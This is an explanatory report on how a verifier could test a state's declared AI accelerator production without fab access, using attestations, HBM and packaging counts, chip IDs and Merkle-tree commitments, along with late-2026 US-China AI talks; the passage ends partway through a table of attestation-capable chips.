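# Checking declared AI chip production against chip attestations, memory supply and packaging counts

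## What is being checked, and why from outside the fab

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Here the term means the finished chip as installed in a server, with one or more pieces of patterned silicon and their memory joined in a single package. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of accelerators at once, so several proposals for international agreements on AI start with a count of how many each state has. When a state buys its accelerators abroad, the sellers and customs offices have most of the information needed to count them. A state that makes its own can simply report a number. A declaration is the producing state's own statement of what it made in a given period, and the verifier is the foreign state or international body that tests that statement.

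The check is whether the number of AI accelerators a state declares equals the number it made, not what they later compute. The main worry is accelerators that the state made but did not declare. Inspectors stationed at the factory could count output directly. Checking is harder when the state declares a number but keeps inspectors out, which is perhaps the more likely case between rivals.

### From wafer to server

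Chip production starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. Over some months, machines in a fabrication plant, or fab, build circuits on the wafer layer by layer until it carries dozens of copies of the same pattern. Each copy, once cut out, is a die, and the dies that do the calculating are logic dies. Some dies never work, so before the wafer is cut, test equipment touches each die with fine probes and records which ones pass. The share of items started at a production step that come out working is the yield. Fabs guard their yields closely because yield reveals both their costs and how well they have mastered the process. Makers also sell some flawed dies with the faulty part switched off, so counting working dies requires first defining "working".

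Memory is made on a separate production line, often by a different company. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes in stacks, each made of several memory dies connected vertically. A packaging plant mounts these HBM stacks beside the logic dies and connects everything with very dense wiring to form an advanced package. Mistakes at this step are expensive because one bad joint can waste a good logic die and all the good stacks around it.

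After a final test, the package goes onto a board, the board into a server and the server into a data centre. During this process, usually at a test step, the manufacturer gives the accelerator a chip identity, which is a number or cryptographic key unique to that chip. If the accelerator has the right electronics, it can later perform remote attestation, which means sending a remote verifier a signed reply that proves its identity and state.

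| Step | Countable item | Record | Open to an outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer processing | Wafers started and finished | Fab production log | Hardly; purchases of blank wafers give a hint |
| Die test | Working logic dies | Pass or fail for each die, hence the yield | No |
| HBM production | HBM stacks | Memory maker's output and shipping records | Yes, if the supplier or its government shares them |
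| Advanced packaging | Packages completed and scrapped | Orders and scrap records of the packaging plant | Partly; the plant may stand apart from the fab |
| Final test | Accelerators with a chip identity | List of serial numbers or keys | Only if the state hands it over |
| Server assembly and installation | Accelerators in servers | Sales, customs and delivery papers; attestations | Yes, for accelerators that attest |

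*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty under which an international body would monitor much the same chain: HBM fabrication, logic fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly.

Fab logs and die tests would give the most direct count, but both require access to the fab. Wafer counts are less useful because a fab that doubles its yield makes twice as many working dies from the same wafers, without changing its purchases. An outsider can learn more from counting HBM stacks. Each accelerator of a given design uses a fixed number of them, no stack can be in two accelerators at once, and the stacks may well come from another company's factory.

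### Why the fab stays shut

A leading fab's recipes, machine settings and yields are among the most valuable trade secrets in industry, and an inspector who stays for years could learn many of them. A state under foreign export controls has a further reason to refuse inspections, since the inspector would see which foreign machines the fab runs and might work out how it gets parts for them. Sovereignty is another objection, because foreign officials would have standing rights inside a strategic plant.

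None of this is unique to chips. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed past nuclear verification talks and found that the pressures on them included the wish to protect state and commercial secrets, keep national industries competitive and respect sovereignty. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state sees the openness that would demonstrate its compliance as a danger to its security. They regard this tradeoff as the central political challenge for some of the AI agreements they examine.

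Still, states have softened such refusals before. Baker points out that nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases. A refusal to open a fab is probably best treated as an opening position that may not last.

A rival has equally good reasons not to take the number on trust. If hidden accelerators bring an advantage, each side has to consider that the other may be hiding some, and Baker notes that weak verification gives a state a motive to break the rules before its rival does. Nuclear inspections that concentrated on declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections, though all the weapon programmes behind those missed facilities were discovered or ended before they produced a bomb. A declaration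 of chip output has the same weakness, because it implies that no other chips were made. Harack and colleagues list the lopsided burden of proof for negative claims among the basic challenges of verifying AI agreements.

Under some of the arms limitation treaties that Baker reviewed, each superpower tracked the other's ready-to-use nuclear weapons from outside, using satellites and presumably spies rather than inspectors. Missile silos are visible from orbit, but an AI accelerator is small enough to carry in one hand, so an outside check on chip production has to rely on other evidence. Harack and colleagues distinguish unilateral verification, which a state can carry out alone, from cooperative verification, in which the other side actively helps to prove its case. Chip counts would draw on both, since attestation needs the producing state's cooperation, while records of memory sales may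 need only a foreign supplier's.

### A lower limit and an upper limit

Take an invented state that declares 1,000,000 accelerators for one year, each with 8 HBM stacks. Over the following months 920,000 of them attest.

Each chip that attests must exist, so the state made at least 920,000 accelerators. To get an upper limit, the verifier adds up all the HBM stacks the producer could have used and divides by 8. Every accelerator also needs an advanced package, so the number of packages gives a second upper limit, and the verifier uses the smaller of the two. These limits hold however good the yields were, because scrapped stacks and packages only reduce true production. An honest declaration should lie between the lower and upper limits.

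The two limits have different uses. A state that hides accelerators would probably not let them attest, so the lower limit is unlikely to expose a well-kept secret stock. It is directly useful against a declaration that is too high. A state might overstate its production if it expects a future cap to be based on past output. The draft treaty of Scher and colleagues would let its governing council cap annual chip production. A state could also declare an accelerator that doesn't exist, then secretly make a real one the next year and pass it off as the one already declared.

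The upper limit is the main check against hidden production. The invented declaration implies 8,000,000 stacks. Every 8 stacks beyond that number could have gone into one undeclared accelerator, unless the verifier can trace them to a warehouse, a scrap bin or some other product. Attestation helps indirectly, by accounting for the 7,360,000 stacks in the 920,000 accelerators that attested. The other 80,000 declared accelerators hold 640,000 stacks. They may be in crates, broken or switched off. They may also be running out of the verifier's sight, which would be a problem of hidden use even though the declared total is true.

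A declaration that falls between the limits can still be false, and the further apart the limits are, the weaker the test. If there were enough memory stacks and packages for far more accelerators than the state declared, it could have produced many in secret and still passed.

Each limit also depends on a condition. The lower limit holds only if identities cannot exist without chips. But the producing state normally oversees the factories that issue the identities, and a key without a chip behind it could let software pose as an accelerator. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats protecting a chip's private key as the main security issue for chips that report their location, because anyone who extracts the key can fake the location. Copying a key does not inflate a chip count if the verifier counts distinct identities. However,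 keys that the manufacturer issued without chips would inflate it, and so would keys that outlive their scrapped chips. Scher and colleagues also warn that current technology for monitoring chips remotely probably has security holes that would let owners get around it, so engineers still have to meet this condition.

The upper limit holds only if the verifier counts every source of memory: imports, domestic production, stocks from earlier years, stacks salvaged from old accelerators, and smuggled goods. Scher and colleagues find it encouraging that two or three companies dominate HBM production. This is less reassuring once a producing state has its own HBM makers, as China is working to have.

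The method's most dangerous feature seems to be that both kinds of failure make the range look narrower than it is. False identities raise the lower limit and missed memory reduces the upper limit, so either one leaves the verifier more confident than the evidence allows.

### Where the idea comes from

Baker's 2023 report contains an early and detailed version of chip accounting, in an appendix that builds on concurrent work by Shavit. Baker describes a hypothetical agreement under which every cutting-edge AI chip carries a unique identifier, and states keep an international organisation informed of the existence, location, specifications and identifiers of these chips and of the machines that make them. A state could still produce chips in secret by understating the output of declared machines, adding undeclared machines to a declared fab, or building a secret fab. A false production total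 falls under the first of these. Baker's remedies for it are instruments on the machines, guards at the exits, and monitoring of the fab's purchases. Only the last can work without people or equipment at the plant.

Baker's scheme was meant to show that methods with a track record in nuclear verification *could* verify chip accounts, and he says it is not a policy suggestion. He tentatively judges the system highly reliable, but that judgement covers all its overlapping layers together, including inspectors, and does not extend to a version that keeps inspectors out of the fab.

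Scher and Thiergart argued in 2024 for tracking chips through their supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres. They reasoned that developers were learning to spread one training run over many sites, that hidden sites might be hard to find, and that the supply chain was narrow enough to monitor.

The closest precedent for this comparison is *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposed a global registry to which chipmakers, fabs and suppliers would report production volumes, technical specifications and sales. Inspectors would compare the entries with fab output logs, customs and shipping papers, and purchase and deployment data from large users of computing power. A companion scheme would register each chip at manufacture under a cryptographic identifier. A fair part of this comparison would still be possible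 without the fab logs, because customs papers and deployment data come from elsewhere. But the proposal includes no figure for how large a mismatch should cause concern, and that figure matters much more without the fab logs.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, turned the idea into treaty articles. Article V of their draft would have each state register every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators. Each entry would give the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and the state would update it at least every 90 days. Broken chips would count as working ones until the treaty body certified their destruction, so a state could not explain missing chips just by claiming to have scrapped them.

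Article VI of the draft agreement would require monitoring of AI chip production from fabrication onward. Any facility where monitoring is not feasible or not in place would have to stop making AI chips, including a fab that a state keeps closed to monitors. The paper proposing it acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Checking production from outside the fab is a fallback for negotiators who cannot get that clause.

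### The position in late 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but so far not about checking chip production. They held a first AI dialogue in September 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Within days, President Trump and President Xi agreed on a safety channel (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

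It is unclear whether that dialogue has held its promised session, but US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described its purpose in a speech. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik on 11 November, he named prompt warnings of serious AI incidents, shared practice in testing advanced models before release, and human control of the technology, but not chip production.

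The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) carries the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi spoke of working together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. No written statement released after the talks included the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work in practice, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

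On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of what they would contain, when negotiators would settle them or how they would apply (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). The guardrails could in principle come to include declarations of chip output, but nothing Trump or Bessent announced in November obliges either state to declare its output.

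Trump also said that day that he wanted only older American chips to go to China, and that he could accept none going at all. But he acknowledged that China makes chips too, and would make its own if it could not buy them. The more China relies on its own chips, the less American export records show about how many accelerators it has, and the more any count depends on a production figure that only China can declare.

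## Fixing the declaration so that it can be tested

Before anyone can test the statement "we made 1,000,000 chips", the state has to say what it counted. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, points out that people use "chip" to mean either a single die or the complete packaged device. Many accelerators now have two or more logic dies in one package, so a count of dies can exceed a count of packages by a factor of two or more.

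### Dies, packages and cards

Anyone who mistook dies for accelerators would overestimate the planned 2026 output of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, by more than a factor of two. According to unnamed sources in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, the company planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C accelerators that year, each with two logic dies, and 100,000 of a new model with four. The same sources put its planned output at up to 1.6 million dies. The accelerator and die figures describe the same production: 600,000 × 2 + 100,000 × 4 = 1,600,000 dies, in 700,000 packages.

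Nvidia has confused its customers in the same way. It named its NVL72 server rack after the 72 packages inside. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the next rack would be called the NVL144, although the amount of silicon would hardly change. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU* explains that Nvidia had decided to count dies instead of packages from then on. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, predicted that this would annoy everyone and need constant clarification. Nvidia seems to have dropped the new name, since Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes the finished product as an NVL72 with 72 two-die processors.

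A card is a circuit board that holds one or more accelerators. According to NVIDIA's manual for its management software, several processors on one board may share a board serial number, so a verifier who counted those serial numbers could miss accelerators. In the table, each of the invented state's accelerators has two logic dies, and each card holds two accelerators.

| Unit | Invented state, one year | Huawei's 2026 plan, from Gulf News | Nvidia's new rack |
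|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 2,000,000 | 1,600,000 | 144 |
| Packages (accelerators) | 1,000,000 | 700,000 | 72 |
| Cards | 500,000 | Not reported | Not reported |

The package is probably the best unit to declare, because the memory and packaging counts both convert into it directly. It also covers accelerators that a state builds around foreign silicon. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found logic dies from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC inside Huawei's 910C, along with South Korean memory. A declaration of what Chinese fabs produced would leave those accelerators out. If a state sends its own dies to a foreign plant for packaging, it should also declare the resulting accelerators.

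"Made in this period" needs a definition as well. Huawei's reported totals for 2025 and 2026 include dies already in stock and the company's own yield estimates, so they are not a record of what was produced in either year. A workable rule is to count an accelerator in the period when its package passes final test, regardless of when the fab made the dies.

The agreement must also specify which chip models it covers. Al Ramiah and colleagues make defining a high-performance AI chip the first step in building their proposed global registry.

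### What each entry contains

The verifier can't look up individual accelerators from a total, so the total must be backed by a list with one entry for each accelerator. Arms control researchers have worked on a similar list for nuclear warheads. Perry (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, proposes a "passport" for each warhead, to which its owner adds a record whenever the warhead is moved, repaired or dismantled. Each record includes the time, place, status and operation, among other things. An accelerator's entry needs fewer fields.

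| Field | Invented entry | Use to the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Type A, all parts working | Fixes the number of logic dies and the performance |
| Identity | Two die numbers and one public key | Ties the entry to one physical chip and to its attestations |
| Production period | March, by date of final test | Puts the accelerator in one period only |
| Packaging site | Plant 2 | Allows comparison with that plant's output |
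| HBM stacks | 8 | Gives the memory that this accelerator used up |
| Status | Stored | Separates chips that should attest from chips that cannot |

The declaration has to state the number of HBM stacks for each model because that number can be zero. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's Ascend 950PR probably uses slower, cheaper memory instead of HBM, and estimates that this model will make up 750,000 of the 1.5 million accelerators Huawei produces in 2026. If that is right, a count of HBM stacks can't set an upper limit on half of Huawei's output. A declaration that gave only one total for all models would hide this.

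The packaging site field is useful only if the verifier knows which sites exist. Scher and Thiergart would require the key companies in the chip supply chain to register their production facilities with a central verifier, and the field could then refer to that register.

Status is the one field that should change over time, which also makes it the easiest to abuse. Perry proposes adding a new entry for each event and never overwriting the old one. Each new entry includes a code calculated from the previous entry, so altering an old entry would create a mismatch with the code in the next. The parties also agree in advance which events may follow which. For accelerators, a rule could bar any change from "scrapped" back to "shipped". Perry also allows for honest irregularities. If a blizzard delays a train carrying a warhead for longer than the treaty allows, the owner marks the entry as an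 exception and gives the reason. A fire at a warehouse storing accelerators might be handled the same way.

Most earlier proposals would put such records in a registry that others can consult. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes a directory built by following each chip from the fab through packaging to its final owner, who is then recorded under the chip's unique ID. All sides would have to trust the directory. Shavit expects to count the chips by monitoring the production lines at the fabs, for instance with continuous video of key machines. A state that keeps inspectors out of its fab won't allow that, and it may not want to give a rival the full list of its accelerators either. It would need a way to prevent later changes to the list while keeping it secret.

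### A readable number and a secret key

Most of the identities such a list needs probably exist already. An electronic chip ID (ECID) is a number that the maker writes permanently into a die. It typically encodes the production lot (a group of wafers that go through the fab together), the wafer's number within the lot, and the die's x and y coordinates on the wafer. Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers* shows a 64-bit example, with 24 bits for the lot, 6 for the wafer, 16 for the coordinates and the rest in reserve. Manufacturers want this information because it lets them trace a failure in a finished system back to the wafer and correct the process (Electronic Products & Technology, 2017). The general format has been part of an industry standard, IEEE 1149.1, since 2013.

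The factory writes the ECID while it is testing the dies, before it cuts up the wafer, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Fingerprinting Chips for Traceability*. It typically does this by blowing microscopic fuses, and no one can restore a blown fuse. Cankaya writes in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips it made* that an inspector can read the number through four or five test pins on the circuit board, without opening the package. Someone could spoil an ECID by blowing more fuses, but to write a number of their choice they would have to open the package and rebuild the circuit with a focused ion beam, which is hard to do once and much harder to do thousands of times.

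Chinese accelerators appear to have similar identifiers. Huawei's *Ascend 950 DCMI API* lists a software function that reads a die ID, and Huawei's *Querying Real-Time Device Status* describes a tool that shows the card's serial number, the chip ID and the die ID separately. openUBMC's *Get Chip DIEID Info* (2025) documents a server management command that reads the die ID of chips from HiSilicon, Huawei's design subsidiary. A verifier can use these numbers as long as they are unique, even if they don't encode a wafer position.

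An ECID is good evidence when an inspector reads it from the chip, but it proves very little over a network, because anyone who has seen it can copy it. A computer with no accelerators could send a million valid ECIDs to a remote verifier. Remote proof requires the chip to sign the verifier's challenges with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The verifier checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't be used to sign.

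Fuses can also store secret keys, but Semiconductor Engineering reports that attackers can compromise keys stored this way. Designers often prefer a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives its identity from tiny random differences between chips. One common version uses memory cells, each of which tends to settle at zero or one when the power comes on. The pattern across many cells differs from chip to chip, and error correction turns it into a stable key.

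The declaration must put the ECIDs and the public key in the same entry. Otherwise the state could list 1,000,000 genuine dies and 1,000,000 working keys without showing that they belong together, and another device holding the keys could sign in place of chips running elsewhere. An inspector who later reads a die's number can then request a signature from that same chip. In a two-die accelerator, the entry also shows which two ECIDs share a package, so if each die has its own key, the verifier knows to count two replies as one accelerator.

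A state can complete this link only after packaging, because the ECID exists before the package does. The extra work may be modest. An engineer at Amkor, a large packaging company, told Semiconductor Engineering that cameras scan a code on each package's base at every assembly step, and the plant links that code to the barcode on the finished package. This tracking gives the maker most of what it needs to work out which dies went into which packages.

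### How four chips become one code

A commitment lets the state fix its list on a given day without showing it to anyone. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code of fixed length. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same code or recover an unpredictable text from its code.

If the state hashed the whole list at once, it would have to reveal the whole list to prove that any one entry was in it. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing in layers. The example below uses four accelerators, A, B, C and D, and a hash function H.

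1. The state adds a long random number to each entry and hashes the two together. This gives four codes: a, b, c and d.
2. It hashes the codes in pairs: ab = H(a, b) and cd = H(c, d).
3. It hashes the two results: root = H(ab, cd).
4. It publishes the root, along with the total of four accelerators, and keeps the rest secret.

Months later, the verifier asks about accelerator C. The state hands over C's entry and random number, plus the codes d and ab. The verifier hashes the entry with its random number to get c, hashes c with d to get cd, and hashes ab with cd. If the result equals the published root, this entry was in the original list. If the state had changed C's status from "stored" to "scrapped", c would be different, and so would every code computed from it. The verifier can't read the entries for A, B and D from the codes it receives.

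Proofs stay short even when the declaration is long. A tree for the invented state's 1,000,000 entries has 20 layers above the entries, so the state needs only 20 codes to prove that any one entry is in the tree. The common SHA-256 function produces codes of 32 bytes, so the 20 codes take up 640 bytes.

The random numbers are needed because ECIDs are easy to guess. Without them, a verifier could hash every plausible combination of lot, wafer and coordinates and see which ones matched. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes such a tree, designed for North Korea's nuclear sites. It adds a second random number, supplied by the inspecting side, to prove that the state made the commitment after receiving that number. It also divides each entry into levels, so that the state can reveal a site's location and status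 first and its inventory shortly before an inspection. Perry goes further and hides every field separately, which would let a state show that an accelerator is in storage without revealing which plant packaged it.

Rivals may distrust each other's hash functions. Perry joins American and Russian hash functions end to end, so a forger would have to defeat both. China has its own standard, SM3, which could be used in the same way.

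In the warhead system, Perry's commitments hide even the number of warheads, but here the verifier needs to test the declared total. A root doesn't reveal how many entries lie beneath it, so the state should publish the total and number its entries from 1 to 1,000,000. The verifier can then ask for entry 734,112 and expect the state to produce it.

### A commitment for TSMC's records

Cankaya, who writes about verifying AI agreements, wants TSMC to do this now for all the AI chips it has made. The company would put its chip IDs in a Merkle tree and publish a new root each time it added a batch, without disclosing the batch's size. The IDs would stay private, though inspectors with clearance might see them later if needed. He argues that this would cost practically nothing.

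Cankaya's immediate concern is smuggling. In December 2025, he notes, American authorities shut down a network that had sent or tried to send at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China. An employee helping such a network could delete the diverted chips' records from TSMC's database, and ordinary access controls may not stop an insider backed by a state. A published root would expose the deletion. He also argues for acting early, because a commitment is more credible if it predates the dispute in which someone relies on it.

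The proposal assumes that TSMC has a complete record. Cankaya infers this from the age of the ECID standard and from the need of any chipmaker to track its yields and faults. He writes "most definitely" in his title but "in all likelihood" in the text. The inference is reasonable, but only TSMC can confirm whether the archive covers every AI chip and whether all of it has been kept.

If a state has its own fabs, a commitment by TSMC would cover only some of the dies in its accelerators. It could help identify foreign dies, such as the ones Huawei stockpiled, but the state's own fabs would have to publish roots for everything else.

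### A fixed list can still be false

A commitment stops the state from editing its list but does not make the list true. If the state leaves an accelerator out on the first day, the root will still match the shortened list.

Cankaya calls the scenario of a fraudulent original record somewhat contrived, because someone would have had to make secret chips before governments much wanted them and pressure TSMC without outsiders or whistleblowers noticing. That seems fair for TSMC's past production. The argument is much less reassuring when a state is about to declare its output under an agreement, because the state has a motive to hide chips and authority over the fab.

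Perry's warhead system has the same weakness, since it takes its data from the American and Russian inventory databases. Perry argues that both states have good reason to keep these accurate, because a false record could lead them to lose track of a warhead and foreign surveillance might expose the falsehood. Chipmakers need accurate records too, but a state can hide accelerators without falsifying the fab's database. It can keep the full database for its engineers and leave a few production lots out of the copy it commits to.

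The commitment does make the state fix its list before it knows what the verifier will find. Suppose the invented state publishes its root in January, and in June the verifier finds that memory suppliers delivered enough stacks for 1,100,000 accelerators. Without the commitment, the state could then claim to have discovered 100,000 scrapped accelerators and add them to its list. Because it committed in January, it has to explain the difference using the list as it stood then. The state therefore has to publish its root before the verifier shares any of its own counts.

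Fixing the declaration also lets the verifier test it with any stray chip it obtains. If the verifier buys an accelerator on the grey market or seizes one from smugglers, it can read the ECID and ask the state to open the matching entry. A state that never listed the chip cannot do so. Philippe and colleagues use the same threat in their scheme for North Korea, where a suspicious site missing from the declaration leads to a special inspection. They expect the risk of exposure to push the state to declare everything at the outset. That risk is smaller with accelerators, which are easier to hide than missile bases and far more numerous.

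Random checks work well for finding entries that have no corresponding chip. Baker, drawing on Shavit, describes inspectors who pick a random sample of the identifiers a site claims to hold and ask to see those chips. If 1% of the invented state's entries were fictitious, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. The same sample would not detect omitted accelerators, because every chip on the shortened list is real.

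### What the list gives away

A state might still object that the entries would expose its yields. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that each wafer has room for 60 dies, and that the verifier has seen ECIDs from 42 positions on one wafer. It then knows that the wafer's yield was at least 70%, and the missing positions suggest where the defects are. Even a small sample reveals something about total production if the lot numbers run in sequence. In the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production quite accurately from the serial numbers of captured tanks.

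The easiest remedy is to keep each die's unique ID but not reveal what it encodes. In *iwrl6432 die id for sdk 5 5*, a customer asked Texas Instruments how to decode the die ID of one of its chips, and the company replied that it could not share the decoding. A producing state could likewise scramble its lot numbers and coordinates with a secret key before writing them into the die. Each number would still be unique, but the sequence would be unreadable. The verifier would then lose some evidence, because a number missing from a readable sequence belongs either to a faulty die or to an accelerator that the state didn't declare.

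The choice of unit also helps limit what the declaration reveals. If the list includes only accelerators that pass final test, it omits dies that failed on the wafer and packages that failed later. But each failed package may have used up 8 good HBM stacks, which the verifier will want to know about. One compromise is to declare a single scrap figure for the whole year, which reveals the average packaging yield but not how fast it improved.

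Batches can reveal the same things more slowly. If the state published a root after every 10,000 accelerators, anyone could follow the pace of production from the publication dates. Cankaya's undisclosed batch sizes partly prevent this, and publishing on a fixed day each month would do more. The state should also keep the depth of the tree constant by filling unused places with entries marked "empty", because the number of codes in a proof otherwise shows roughly how many entries the batch has. Philippe and colleagues do much the same on their map of North Korea, where each of the 151,200 grid points gets a commitment although they expect only 100 to 200 to contain a site.

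The state could in principle prove facts about the whole list without opening any of it. Perry uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that hidden data obey a rule without revealing anything else, to show that each change in a warhead's record is lawful. Similar proofs might show that all 1,000,000 entries have different identities and that their stacks add up to 8,000,000. But Perry designed the system for several updates a day, and the invented state finishes about 2,700 accelerators a day, so someone would first have to show that the proofs remain practical at that scale.

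A less elegant option is to let a neutral body hold the full list and report only the totals. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) recommends neutral verification authorities and privacy-preserving data sharing as ways around the industry's secrecy, although it mainly addresses chip tampering. Both rivals would have to trust the neutral body with production data they refuse to show each other.

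## Counting the chips that attest

Once the state has finalized its list, the verifier can start sending challenges to the chips on it. In the invented example, 920,000 of the 1,000,000 declared accelerators have sent at least one valid reply by the end of the following year. That total is only as reliable as the individual replies, so it helps to follow one from start to finish.

### One attestation, step by step

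1. Before the chip leaves the factory, its maker stores a secret key in it and issues a certificate, which is a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. The maker signs through a chain of keys that leads back to one root key.
2. The verifier sends the chip a challenge, a long random number that it uses only once.
3. The chip computes measurements, which are short codes that depend on its firmware and settings, and signs them together with the challenge.
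4. Software on the server sends back the signed reply and the certificate. The verifier doesn't have to trust this software, because it can block a reply but can't forge one.
5. The verifier traces the certificate to the root key, confirms that the maker has not revoked it, and checks the signature and the challenge. It can then compare the measurements with reference values from the maker.

A developer's outline on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, follows nearly the same order. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results of the check for an Nvidia chip, including an identifier for the individual device, its hardware model, whether the challenge matched, and whether the certificate is valid, expired or revoked. A count needs these items but not most of the others, which concern driver and firmware versions.

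The verifier has to generate the challenges itself and keep them unpredictable. If the state knew them in advance, it could have each chip sign a year's worth of replies, move the chip to a secret site and go on submitting the stored replies.

A valid reply shows that a device holding this key was switched on at some time between the challenge and the reply. It doesn't show where the chip was or what it was computing. The load on the verifier is light, since a million replies a month averages one every 2.6 seconds.

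### One identity, one chip

Each identity counts once, however often the chip attests. An accelerator that attests every day for a year adds one to the total, and so does one that attests once in March and burns out in April. A state can't inflate the total by moving chips between data centres before each check, because the same identities would appear again.

| What the verifier receives | Effect on the count | Next step |
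|---|---|---|
| First valid reply from a declared identity | Adds 1 | Record the date and the production batch |
| Later replies from that identity | None | Update the date of the last reply |
| Separate replies from two dies in one package | Add 1 in total | Check that one entry lists both dies |
| Good signature, unexpected measurements | Adds 1 provisionally | Ask about repairs and software versions |
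| Old challenge or bad signature | None | Send a new challenge |
| Valid reply from an identity outside the declaration | None; goes on a separate list | Ask the state to open the matching entry |
| One identity active in two distant places | Stays at 1 | Raise an alarm |

The verifier also has to count the right key. In a design by Huawei researchers for the company's Ascend accelerators, each chip derives new keys from its permanent root key for every session. A verifier who counted session keys would count the same accelerator again each time somebody used it.

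To recognise one identity in two places, the verifier needs to know roughly where replies come from. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 5 milliseconds after the challenge left can't have come from more than 500 kilometres away. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describes such a method, in which trusted "landmark" servers time the replies and the chips use the attestation functions they already have. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, estimates that setting up a software version and maintaining it for several years would probably cost less than $1 million.

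Suppose two landmark servers 2,000 kilometres apart query the same identity in the same minute, and each receives a reply within 5 milliseconds. The two sources are at least 1,000 kilometres apart, so one chip can't have sent both replies. If the replies had come a week apart, someone might have moved the chip, and the verifier would check the shipping record first.

A cloned identity of this kind could mean that someone had extracted a chip's key. O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, list protection against tampering by state-level attackers among the field's open challenges. The second device may be an undeclared accelerator running under a declared identity, so the alarm deserves attention even though the count stays at one.

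### Which accelerators can attest in 2026

Nvidia has the best-documented attestation system. It grew out of confidential computing, a way of running work on someone else's server so that the server's operator can't read or alter it. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chip generations as supporting confidential computing with device attestation. Nvidia also supports attestation reports from Ampere, the generation before Hopper.

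A genuine H100 in an unsupported server may be unable to attest through confidential computing, even if its owner is willing. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that confidential computing on these two generations requires server processors with particular features, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. On Hopper, the mode for several chips at once works only in one type of air-cooled server with eight accelerators. For Blackwell's B200, NVIDIA has released the single-accelerator mode for general use.

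These restrictions may ease. The programme of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) includes a June talk on extending Nvidia's attestation to whole racks, fleet monitoring and "out-of-band" checks, which usually run through a server's management hardware. Rack-level attestation would be especially useful for a count, because if only 70 of a rack's 72 accelerators reply, the verifier knows which rack to check for the other two.

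Huawei (2025) describes a similar capability for its Ascend accelerators in a security white paper. Ascend chips have a built-in hardware root of trust, a protected component that holds keys and checks the firmware. They can produce a remote attestation report with the chip's identity and security status, which is what a count needs. But Huawei describes Ascend processors in general and does not say which models have this capability or who holds the root keys. Whether the 950PR has it could make a large difference to the count, since Epoch AI expects that model to make up half of Huawei's output in 2026.

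In *GUARDAIN*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues built an attestation prototype on Huawei's older Ascend 910A by modifying its firmware. At manufacture, the vendor writes a key into the chip's fuses that identifies the chip and that no one can read out. Because the design needs no new hardware, a firmware update might bring attestation to some Ascend chips already in use. But this is a research prototype, and it doesn't show that the 910C or 950PR sold today can attest.

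Huawei also publishes the commands for attestation on its Kunpeng server processors. The user supplies a random 64-byte challenge, then reads out a report and the device's certificate. This helps check a server, but a server can hold several accelerators or none, so Kunpeng replies can't substitute for Ascend replies.

For other Chinese designs, such as those of Cambricon and Hygon, a verifier should not assume that the chips can attest until the maker has documented the attestation procedure for each model and someone has tested it on a purchased chip. If a large share of the declared chips can't attest, the lower limit will be far below the declaration even when the state is honest.

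| Accelerator | Documented attestation | Holder of the root keys | Main difficulty for a count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell | Yes | Nvidia | Needs particular server processors |
| Nvidia Rubin | Yes, including whole racks | Nvidia | Very new |
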